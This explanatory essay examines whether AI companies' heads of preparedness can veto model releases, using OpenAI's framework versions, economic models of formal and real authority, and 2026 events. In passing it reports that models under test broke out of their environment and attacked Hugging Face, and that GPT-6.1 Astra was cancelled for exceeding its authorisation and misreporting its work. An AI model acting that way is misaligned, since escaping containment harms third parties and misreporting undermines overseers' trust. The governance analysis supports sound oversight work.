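# Do heads of preparedness at AI companies have the power to stop a release?

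## The job, the decisions it concerns and what counts as authority

A head of preparedness leads an AI company's work to find out whether a new model could help cause a catastrophe and to put protections in place beforehand. The title comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Officer with comparable duties, and several other developers have a similar post or group. These companies compete to release models, so sooner or later someone in this job will conclude that a model is not safe enough while colleagues want to release it. The question is whether that person can stop the release or only advise against it.

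Outsiders have a hard time telling whether a head of preparedness can stop a release. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI slowed work on a model named Astra in August 2026 because of its hacking ability, and had not said who made that decision. A slowdown that a safety officer forced on an unwilling chief executive would look the same to outsiders as one the chief executive wanted. Cases where the officer is overruled are even harder to see, because an officer who objects in a meeting, loses and stays in the job leaves no public trace.

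The outside evaluators OpenAI has since let in probably won't settle it either. In November 2026 the company signed agreements giving four independent evaluators access to its models and internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their assignments concern how the models behave and whether the safeguards work. If an employee told them who had overruled whom, they would have trouble publishing it. Apollo Research, one of the four, may not publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms reproduced in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

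### What the job consists of

OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025. According to the advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, the head builds capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous field, and establishes threat models, which detail who could do severe harm with the model and how. The head also oversees the design of safeguards.

Biological weapons are a good example of how these tasks fit together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a process in which testers measure how much a model would help someone make and use such a weapon, across five stages from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. If the model is capable enough, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it, such as training it to refuse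 these requests, monitoring what users ask for, or limiting access to trusted customers.

The salary was $555,000 a year plus equity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025), "This will be a stressful job." The head would lead a "small, high-impact team" in the Safety Systems department. The contract was at-will, a US arrangement that generally lets an employer dismiss someone at any time without giving a reason.

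The job advertisement does not mention a power to stop a launch. It says the head must make sure that test results "directly inform launch decisions", and that the ideal candidate can "align diverse stakeholders around safety decisions". Someone without the power to stop a launch would have to rely on that kind of persuasion. SiliconANGLE's article *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a stronger role, with duties that include determining when a model needs restrictions on its deployment. However, a job advertisement is weak evidence about power, because a company may give an officer rights that it never mentions to applicants.

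Altman filled the post in February 2026. In August, while denying a report that it had disbanded the preparedness team, OpenAI told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The single job in the advertisement may no longer exist in that form, so Jain's authority also matters in determining who can stop a release.

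### One model's path from training to the public

A company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they require and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports that these policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections for it are ready. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards. OpenAI has two for each kind of risk. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. A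 High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Astra passed through most of the points at which someone could have stopped it.

The first decisions concerned training. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that much of the open-source AI world depends on. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

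A company can also stop internal use of a model, separately from its release. This matters because the models in the Hugging Face attack did the damage during testing, so a check at the moment of sale would have come too late. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

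OpenAI then delayed external release too. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold but that the safeguards were now good enough. It promised in *Path to Astra* (2026) to release the model soon, with advanced cybersecurity work open at first only to a small group of testers. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

In a go/no-go decision, a company chooses to release a model, hold it back or, as with Astra, release it with conditions. Whoever decides has to weigh the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and accept it on the company's behalf. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the decision after an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, gives a recommendation.

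OpenAI cancelled the release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe*. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. These complaints are about conduct, and Jain did not mention a capability threshold. Jain's public explanation also does not prove that Jain made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not be the one to make it.

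The last point at which a model can be stopped is withdrawal after release, where the published procedures are least detailed. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, it commits to checking the evidence and reviewing whether the safeguards are still sufficient. If a danger is developing quickly, the chair of the Safety Advisory Group should arrange an immediate response with the company's leadership. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, response teams investigate and contain incidents. Neither document names an officer who can withdraw a model. The companion document mentions the head of preparedness once, in a list of people who may propose changes to it.

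OpenAI has since made the sequence more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and a committee of the board may oversee them.

### Four levels of power

A safety officer could have a little power or a lot at any of these points. The weakest form is a right to be consulted, which means the company has to ask for the officer's view but can then do as it likes. A right to recommend is somewhat stronger because it puts the officer's conclusion on record, so anyone who overrules it does so knowingly and may have to explain why later.

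The next level of authority is the power to delay until someone meets stated conditions. OpenAI gave its staff a version of this in August 2026. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They don't have to persuade the chief executive first. This power covers only activities under way inside the company, not product launches.

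A veto is the power to stop a decision without having to persuade the people who want it. OpenAI's board comes closest to having one, because it may reverse management's decisions.

The power to delay a release is hard to separate from the power to veto it, and much of the later evidence depends on the distinction. OpenAI's condition for releasing a High model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the safety officer decides what counts as sufficient, the officer can withhold approval for as long as the doubt lasts, which is effectively a veto. If the chief executive decides, the officer can recommend against the release and delay it for a time, but can't stop it.

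Formal authority can also differ from real authority. Formal authority is the right to make a decision under written rules, while real authority is actual control over the outcome. An adviser whose advice the chief executive always follows has real authority but no formal authority. An officer with a written veto may have only formal authority if the chief executive can dismiss them at will.

### What commercial pressure consists of

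Here, commercial pressure means anything that makes a delay expensive for the company or the people who run it. The most obvious source is revenue. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion, according to TNW, which is more than $750 million a week. A late model puts only some of that at risk because customers keep paying for older models, but they can leave for a rival that is already selling a newer one.

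OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Investors also add pressure, especially when a stock market listing is in prospect, as it was for OpenAI in 2026. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. Safety work competes with that business for resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches, and admitted that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" in research. The head of preparedness also has a personal financial stake, because the pay package includes equity.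 In a lawsuit in November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. This is a plaintiff's claim, and OpenAI's pauses that summer are evidence against the simplest version of it.

Companies can also have commercial reasons to hold a model back. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reported that when OpenAI hired its head of preparedness from Anthropic, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence said Anthropic's attention to guardrails had helped it win business customers. A model that breaks into strangers' computers is bad for sales and even worse for a stock market listing. So a company's decision to hold a model back doesn't show whether its safety officer had to argue for it.

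### Five tests of the officer's power

Five questions help to tell an officer with power from one with a title.

1. Who appoints and dismisses the officer? People who serve at the chief executive's pleasure have reason to ration their objections. Altman announced OpenAI's appointment himself, and the job was at-will.
2. Whom does the officer report to? A direct line to the board offers a way round a chief executive who disagrees. OpenAI advertised a post inside a department.
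3. What information and staff does the officer have? Without testers of their own, officers must judge a model on evidence that other people selected, often people with a launch date to meet.
4. Does a "no" bind? If the release can go ahead anyway, it matters who has to sign for it and whether the board hears of the disagreement.
5. Has anyone ever used it? An unused veto may be so strong that nobody provokes it, or it may be a dead letter. Only cases in which somebody powerful wanted to go ahead can tell these apart.

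No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. Written rules can establish who appoints the officer and whether the officer's refusal is formally binding, but they may commit a company to very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of the framework's text. Rules also change. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

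Economic theory can show when an adviser with no veto still changes decisions. Appointment records give some evidence of how secure the officers' jobs are. Disputes and resignations reveal only the defeats that somebody made public. A cancelled release shows that the company can stop a release, but seldom who made the decision. Unlike AI companies, banks have had enough chief risk officers, for long enough, to allow statistical comparison. Accident inquiries at NASA and Boeing can show how warnings moved through an organisation, but only in cases that ended badly. Surveys record what experts and staff believe or want. The law determines whether anyone outside the company can enforce its promises, and whether an officer who objects has any protection against dismissal.

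## When an adviser can stop a release: models from economics

A head of preparedness with no veto can still decide whether a model is released if the chief executive doesn't know enough to disagree. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, worked out when a subordinate gets this kind of influence. Their paper is about companies in general, but the situation it describes is close to a release decision.

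### Why an uninformed boss follows advice

The model has a boss and a subordinate, who must choose one of several projects or none. At an AI company, the projects could be releasing an AI model to everyone, releasing it to a few trusted customers, or releasing it after adding a safeguard. At first neither person can tell the projects apart, and both know that a bad choice could be very harmful.

The boss and the subordinate can both work to find out more. Each learns either all the facts or nothing, and the boss learns them with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. Effort raises these probabilities but is a burden, measured by g(E) for the boss and h(e) for the subordinate. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. How far their interests agree is measured by α and β, which are both above 0 and at most 1. The boss receives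 αB on average if the subordinate gets his favourite, and the subordinate receives βb on average if the boss gets hers. At 1, the two people want the same thing.

When the boss has the formal right to decide, the payoffs are:

- Boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)
- Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − h(e)

The first term in each line covers the case where the boss knows the facts and picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate recommends. The second term covers the case where only the subordinate knows them, which gives him real authority even though she keeps the formal authority. He recommends his favourite and she accepts, because accepting brings her αB on average, doing nothing brings her nothing, and choosing blindly could be a disaster.

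Suppose, with invented numbers, that the head of preparedness learns the facts about a model 90% of the time and the chief executive does so 20% of the time. The head of preparedness then has real authority in the 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9) where only they know the facts. If the chief executive learns the facts 80% of the time, the figure drops to 18% (0.2 × 0.9).

How hard the boss and the subordinate each investigate depends on the other. The boss investigates until (1 − αe)B = g′(E), and the subordinate until (1 − E)b = h′(e), where g′ and h′ are their marginal costs of effort. She therefore investigates more when the stakes are higher or she trusts him less, and he investigates less when she investigates more. The stakes of releasing a flagship model are very high, so the chief executive has good reason to become informed. The officer's real authority is therefore likely to be greatest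 on minor releases.

Applying the model to safety has a more basic problem. Aghion and Tirole point out that the boss gives way completely only because she prefers any project the subordinate would propose to no project at all. A safety officer often recommends no project, or at least a delay. The officer's knowledge also gives them power only if the chief executive is unwilling to decide without it, and she may be willing to launch a finished AI model without knowing all the facts because earlier launches didn't end in catastrophe.

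Urgency can also help the subordinates who want to launch instead of the safety officer. In a version of the model where the boss investigates only after receiving a proposal, she checks less carefully when the product will soon be obsolete. AI models become obsolete quickly, and the people who built them usually propose the launch, so a hurried chief executive may approve it with little scrutiny and never consider the safety officer's view.

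Aghion and Tirole also consider what happens if the boss gives the subordinate the formal right to decide. Now he picks his favourite whenever he knows the facts, and she gets hers only when he doesn't and she does:

- Boss: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g(E)
- Subordinate: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − h(e)

If neither changes their effort, the boss loses Ee(1 − α)B by handing over the right. Formal authority matters only when both people know the facts, which happens with probability Ee, and still want different things, which 1 − α measures. A veto is a narrower right because it covers only refusals, but the same logic applies. It is useful when the chief executive has read the same test results as the officer and wants to launch anyway.

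### Why warnings lose force as interests diverge

So far the boss has known roughly how far to trust the advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an adviser can communicate when the listener knows that the adviser wants something different. They found that the adviser reports only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener does better when the two have more similar preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired part of the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

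Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) set the problem inside a company, where a regional manager wants to invest more than the chief executive does. The same setup applies to safety if the manager becomes a safety officer and investment becomes caution. Let m be an AI model's danger, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let y be the amount of caution the chief executive chooses. The chief executive wants y to equal m and has a payoff of −(y − m)². The safety officer wants slightly more caution, m + b, where b is the size of the disagreement, and has a payoff of −(y − m − b)². Only the officer knows m.

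Suppose b is 0.1 and the chief executive takes every report at face value. An officer who finds a danger of 0.4 will report 0.5, because that produces the caution she wants. The chief executive realises this and starts to discount her reports, so she exaggerates more, and precise figures become worthless. Rough categories can still be credible. In lecture notes on the model, Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) derives the boundaries between categories when every level of danger is equally likely. Each boundary equals twice the previous one, minus the one before that, plus 4b. With b at 0.1, the officer can credibly say only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above it), and the chief executive responds with caution of 0.15 or 0.65. An officer who finds a danger of exactly 0.3 wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so she has no reason to lie about which category the danger falls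 in.

At b = 0.05 the officer can distinguish three categories, and from b = 0.25 upwards she can't convey anything. In this version both would be better off if she could be more precise, but the chief executive would have no reason to believe a more precise report.

In the extreme case, an officer would object to every launch, so her objection to any particular one carries no information. She may still be credible when she compares options. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who wants to make a sale no matter what but can still be honest about which of two goods is better. Similarly, a chief executive could believe an officer about which of two safeguards is more urgent while discounting her view that the launch should wait for both.

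Laboratory experiments support the main prediction. Cai and Wang (*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, 2006) found that people passed on less information when their interests diverged, though still more than the theory predicts. Real safety officers may therefore be more candid than the officer in the model.

### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. Delaying a release costs the company $100 million. A catastrophe would cost the company $5 billion and society as a whole $500 billion. Assume that the delay removes the whole risk and costs society the same $100 million, and that whoever decides compares only average costs.

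Delaying is in the company's interest if the probability of catastrophe times $5 billion is more than $100 million, which means a risk above 2%. The same calculation for society uses $500 billion, so the threshold is 0.02%.

Now the head of preparedness reports a risk of 0.5%. The company's expected loss from going ahead is $25 million, a quarter of what the delay would cost. Society's expected loss is $2.5 billion, or 25 times the cost of the delay. The chief executive can believe the warning, fully understand it and still release the model, even with better tests or a more eloquent head of preparedness.

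The officer has even less influence if the chief executive can't verify her risk figure. Suppose that nine in ten of her warnings concern models with a 0.5% risk and one in ten concerns a model with a 5% risk. An officer who cares about society wants a delay in both cases, so she will describe both as alarming. The average risk behind a warning is 0.95%, which is below the company's threshold, so the chief executive ignores all of them, including the 5% warnings that the company would have wanted to act on for its own sake. The chief executive will act on warnings only when more than a third of them concern the 5% models. If the chief executive could check the test results, the company would act on the 5% warnings but still ignore the 0.5% ones.

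Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found the same pattern in a general model of yes-or-no decisions. Their adviser leans towards approval, so we have to reverse their results to apply them to a safety officer, who leans towards caution. A boss who would launch without advice follows an over-cautious adviser only if their preferences are close. A boss who would otherwise hold the AI model back always follows the advice, because a cautious person's approval is good evidence that the AI model is safe.

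Liability increases the company's own loss from a catastrophe. That loss has to exceed $20 billion for a 0.5% warning to affect the company's decision, so damages of just over $15 billion, about 3% of the loss to society, would be enough. But this works only if the company expects to pay them. A court may not be able to trace the harm to the model, and a company can't pay more than it has.

| Who decides (illustration) | Loss they count | Delay above a risk of | Response to a 0.5% warning |
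|---|---|---|---|
| Company without liability | $5 billion | 2% | Release |
| Company certain to pay $50 billion in damages | $55 billion | 0.18% | Delay |
| Company with a 10% chance of paying $50 billion | $10 billion | 1% | Release |
| Veto holder who counts society's whole loss | $500 billion | 0.02% | Delay |

A veto could have the effect shown in the last row, but only if its holder's incentives differ from the chief executive's. An officer paid partly in equity, as at OpenAI, would have a threshold closer to the company's. A board committee could be more independent. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described its board's Safety and Security Committee as overseeing major model releases. Whether the committee would delay a release at 0.5% depends on what its members stand to gain and lose, and on whether anyone tells them about the warning.

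### The case for a veto and the case against

After OpenAI published the first version of its framework, *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a post by a blogger called Akash, proposed giving the head of the preparedness team and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group each a veto over development and deployment. Akash argued that if either of them thinks a model has an unacceptable chance of causing a catastrophe, that is a good reason not to go ahead, even if the chief executive considers it safe. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi wanted the preparedness team, the advisory group, the company's leadership and the board each to have a veto and an emergency stop button. He objected that OpenAI's structure treated decisions to proceed and to halt the same way, and argued that a potentially dangerous release should need everyone's agreement. OpenAI later revised the framework and left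 final decisions with its leadership.

A commenter on Akash's post replied that a veto would affect who gets the job, because a company that must accept the officer's refusals may choose someone less independent, less cautious or less perceptive. The commenter would rather have an officer who notices problems and has to persuade people than one who can block a launch but never sees a reason to.

The strength of this objection depends on how often the adviser persuades the chief executive. Suppose the sharp adviser notices 90% of serious problems, while the pliable veto holder notices 40% and blocks all of them. The adviser prevents more harm if the chief executive follows more than 44% of the warnings, which is plausible when the adviser and chief executive mostly agree about risk. In the worked example, the chief executive follows none of the 0.5% warnings, so even the pliable veto holder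 does better.

A veto could also make people less willing to speak up. An adviser can mention a small doubt without putting the launch date at risk, but an officer with a veto can't, so she may keep quiet until she is sure. Her colleagues may also tell her less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates share less of what they know with a boss who can overrule them if the boss's interests are far from their own. Engineers who want a launch are in the same position if the officer can block it.

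But in the same model, a veto also gives the officer less reason to hold back her findings, because she no longer has to fear that the chief executive will use them to overrule her. She also has more reason to investigate, because her work is less likely to be wasted. An officer with a veto may therefore notice more than the same person would without one. The objection about selection assumes that the chief executive appoints the officer. If the board appoints her, or she reports to the board, the pressure to choose someone pliable is weaker.

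Another option is to separate the two jobs, with a perceptive adviser running the tests and the board holding the veto. Zvi suggested that if one party decides and another can overrule it, the second in theory makes the decisions. This is true only if the second party knows the facts. A board that hears about a model only from the chief executive will rubber-stamp the launch, just as the uninformed boss does.

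Economic models give little reason to expect a chief executive to volunteer to give the head of preparedness a veto over releases. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a boss often does better by handing a decision to a better-informed subordinate than by asking for advice, because advice loses detail, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. But advice on a yes-or-no decision has little detail to lose. In that setting, Garfagnini and colleagues found that, for a boss with no information of her own, taking advice and handing over the decision produce the same result whenever she would follow the advice. When she would ignore it, she is better off keeping the decision. So a veto changes the outcome only where the chief executive would prefer not to have granted it. A chief executive might still grant one to motivate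 the head of preparedness or to reassure customers, but otherwise it has to come from the board or the law.

Vetoes also block releases that would have been harmless. In the worked example, of every 200 models with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, 199 would cause none. Stopping all 200 costs $20 billion and prevents one loss of $500 billion, so society gains far more than it loses. But the officer will seem to colleagues to have been wrong 199 times.

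Some blocks are mistakes. An officer who takes the blame for a catastrophe but gets no credit for a successful launch might block a release with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe, even though the expected harm is $5 million and the delay costs $100 million. If a rival releases a similar model and the delay removes only half the risk, the threshold above which a delay benefits society doubles to 0.04%. The $100 million also excludes what users lose by waiting, such as help with finding security flaws before attackers do.

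On the other hand, the threat of a veto can improve AI models. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, showed that a veto can be better than delegation, however much the two sides' interests differ, if it makes the subordinate drop poor proposals. A product team that expects a refusal may add safeguards first, so the officer would rarely have to block a release.

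### What the models leave out

A chief executive who overrules the officer today will need her cooperation on the next model, but most of these calculations treat a release as a one-off decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so subordinates have only the power that the boss promises to respect. The boss keeps such a promise as long as the continuing relationship is worth more than the gain from breaking it once. By this reasoning, a chief executive's promise to respect the officer's refusals is least reliable when a single launch is unusually valuable.

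A chief executive may want to be known for leaving safety decisions to the safety staff. Aghion and Tirole, who sketch this possibility without fully modelling it, expect such a boss to give way on small matters but keep overruling people on important ones. The officer also has a reputation to protect. If she saves her warnings for the worst cases, the chief executive has more reason to believe each one, but she has to let some lesser risks pass.

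In the basic model, the subordinate also has no reason to threaten to resign, because the boss's choice never leaves her worse off than having no project. But a safety officer may find a launch intolerable, and her departure could be expensive for the company. In the worked example, going ahead at a 0.5% risk saves the company a net $75 million. If the officer's resignation would cost more than that in lost customers, investors and staff, the chief executive should delay, even though the officer has no veto and the risk hasn't changed. Her threat has to be credible, and it is less credible if she would lose unvested equity by leaving. Support from other staff strengthens the threat, since a company can replace one officer more easily than the researchers who might follow her out.

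## What OpenAI's written rules say about who decides

Under the rules in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, the chief executive makes the final decision on every release. The rules don't mention the head of preparedness. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the chief executive has kept the formal authority, so any real authority the safety staff have must come from what they know and from their place in the process.

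### From test results to a launch decision

The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use them. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision. The SAG also approves the threat models behind OpenAI's capability thresholds. It can make both decisions itself, but neither is about whether to release a model.

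Before a release, staff run automated tests and send the results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. OpenAI decides in advance what score suggests that a model may have crossed a threshold. The SAG can conclude that the model has crossed it, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to misuse the model. The SAG is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how good the tests are, rather than rely on the scores alone.

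A model with High capability also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each and the evidence that they work, and assesses the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or different conditions of release. These options don't include simply recommending against release, although asking for a safeguard that nobody has built yet would have much the same effect until it was built. OpenAI also expects the SAG to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

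Every recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a delegate. Under Appendix B of the framework, that person makes all final decisions and accepts any residual risk.

This weakens what looks like a firm prohibition on releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards. If the SAG finds that the safeguards are insufficient, the leadership may reject its finding. A chief executive who wants to launch can therefore conclude that the model meets the standard and release it without breaking the rule.

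Appendix B goes further and lets the leadership decide without the SAG's participation. Such a decision is still valid, so the SAG has no guaranteed right to be consulted. The appendix also states that the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster", a US Senate term for blocking a vote by refusing to stop talking. Without this clause, the group might have been able to hold up a release indefinitely by repeatedly asking for one more evaluation.

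OpenAI's clause applies equally to decisions to launch a model and decisions to halt one, and Zvi objected to that symmetry. It is reasonable to let the chief executive withdraw a model that starts causing harm overnight without waiting for a committee, but a clause limited to decisions to halt would have allowed that.

Appendix B lets the chief executive designate someone else to make go/no-go decisions and does not restrict whom he may choose. If he chose the head of preparedness, that person would have formal authority to refuse a release until the chief executive withdrew that authority. He could also choose the executive in charge of sales. Appendix B does not require OpenAI to tell the public whom he has chosen.

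### The missing head of preparedness

The closest role in version 2 to head of preparedness is a "safety organization leader", who works with the SAG to oversee how the company designs and follows the framework. That oversight does not include the right to stop a release. The leader is probably not the head of preparedness, because a later OpenAI document lists a Head of Safety Systems separately from the Head of Preparedness, and OpenAI advertised the preparedness job as a post inside the Safety Systems department. The description better fits Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

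The head of preparedness may well sit on the SAG, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of its leaders, though the framework doesn't reserve a seat for anyone. They would have the most influence as chair, because the chair makes any final decisions the group needs and can therefore settle its recommendation even if other members disagree. But OpenAI expects that role to rotate, and the result would still be only a recommendation.

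Version 2 doesn't mention a preparedness team either. According to a disputed report that Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, attributed to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. If OpenAI did so, that would not in itself have broken the framework, though it would have under the original version.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) assigned most of its tasks to the preparedness team. The team ran the tests, forecast how risks would develop, and argued for adding new kinds of risk to the framework. It could also ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to treat a case as urgent, and it wrote a monthly report for the SAG, the leadership and the board.

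Sending the report to all three addressed a problem from the economic models, in which a board that hears about an AI model only from the chief executive can do little except agree. The leadership could change how often the report appeared, which weakened the protection, but OpenAI promised that directors would receive the appropriate documents without having to ask. In version 2, the SAG's recommendations go to the leadership. The board has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but directors have little reason to do so if they don't know that their advisers and their chief executive disagree.

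| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse it | Same |
| Decision without the SAG | Allowed | Allowed |
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Preparedness team | Tests models and reports monthly to SAG, leadership and board | No mention |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
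| Condition for further development | Risk after safeguards is "high" or lower | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the tests | Outside testing where OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority |
| Rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |

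It is less clear than it seems that OpenAI loosened the condition for release, because the beta's limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Under the beta, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if it first brought the score down to "medium", for example by restricting the model to trusted customers.

The larger difference is in how OpenAI measures the effect of the safeguards. In 2023 it planned to run the same tests on the model before and after adding them and compare the scores. By 2025 it considered this approach flawed. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and that reveals little about what a determined attacker could get out of it. Version 2 calls for evidence about each safeguard instead, which is probably better science. But it makes a safety officer's case harder to argue, because pointing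 to a score of "high" and a rule against releasing anything above "medium" is easier than persuading the chief executive that a risk is not "sufficiently" small.

Even in 2023 the chief executive had some control over the scores, because the SAG's chair had to forward proposed changes in a model's risk level to the leadership for a final decision. The beta has two invented scenarios that show how this would work. In one, the preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. The SAG and the chief executive agree, the board doesn't overrule them, and training may not continue until safeguards are in place. In the other, about a model's power to persuade people, everyone again accepts the team's findings. OpenAI gave no example in which the chief executive disagrees, which is the case that matters most for the officer's authority.

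Version 2 also gave lower priority to safety drills, which were rehearsals for an emergency. OpenAI had wanted the drills to include ways to "stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture", a rare acknowledgement in the rules that commercial pressure might affect a safety decision. In version 2 it favoured continuous attacks on its own safeguards, which test the technology but not the managers.

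OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, so the beta's persuasion scenario would no longer start the process. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit the definition of severe harm and moved it to other policies.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as setting stricter requirements for what counts as sufficiently minimizing a risk. In some ways it is stricter. The Safeguards Report puts the case for a release in writing, where directors or investigators could later find it. The leadership is now explicitly responsible for accepting residual risk, so a chief executive would find it harder to claim afterwards that the decision was collective. Version 2 also requires safeguards against a model that misbehaves by itself, in some cases before large-scale use inside the company. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework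 under OpenAI's policy for raising concerns.

These improvements mostly concern the quality of the evidence and the record. Other changes shifted power from the safety staff toward the chief executive. The board no longer helps appoint the SAG or receives automatic reports, and the preparedness team no longer has a written role.

### When a rival goes first

Under the clause about rivals, if a cautious officer argues that the safeguards are too weak, the leadership can now reply that another company has already released something as dangerous with less protection. Version 2 doesn't assign anyone to judge whether a rival has done this, so the general rule applies and the leadership decides.

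The clause's conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat. OpenAI has to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so outsiders would at least find out. It also has to confirm rigorously that the rival's release has happened and share information to support its claim that it remains more protective.

Rivals can also affect the decision without those conditions being met. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it must consider the baseline risk from other companies' models. It may accept a safeguard that it would consider inadequate if people couldn't already get similar help elsewhere. The SAG could do this in an ordinary review, without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its requirements.

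A delay prevents less harm when rivals already offer the same capability, so this isn't necessarily a loophole. But every company can reason this way about the others.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Under these rules, only the board can overrule the chief executive. It set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and included Altman, the chief executive, as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. After a 90-day review, the committee recommended changes, which OpenAI adopted that September.

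OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent committee and did not list Altman among its members. The chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

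The same announcement describes the strongest power in any of OpenAI's documents. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. This could amount to a veto, depending on who decides when a concern has been addressed, which OpenAI didn't specify. It's also somewhat unclear whether the committee can order a delay without the rest of the board.

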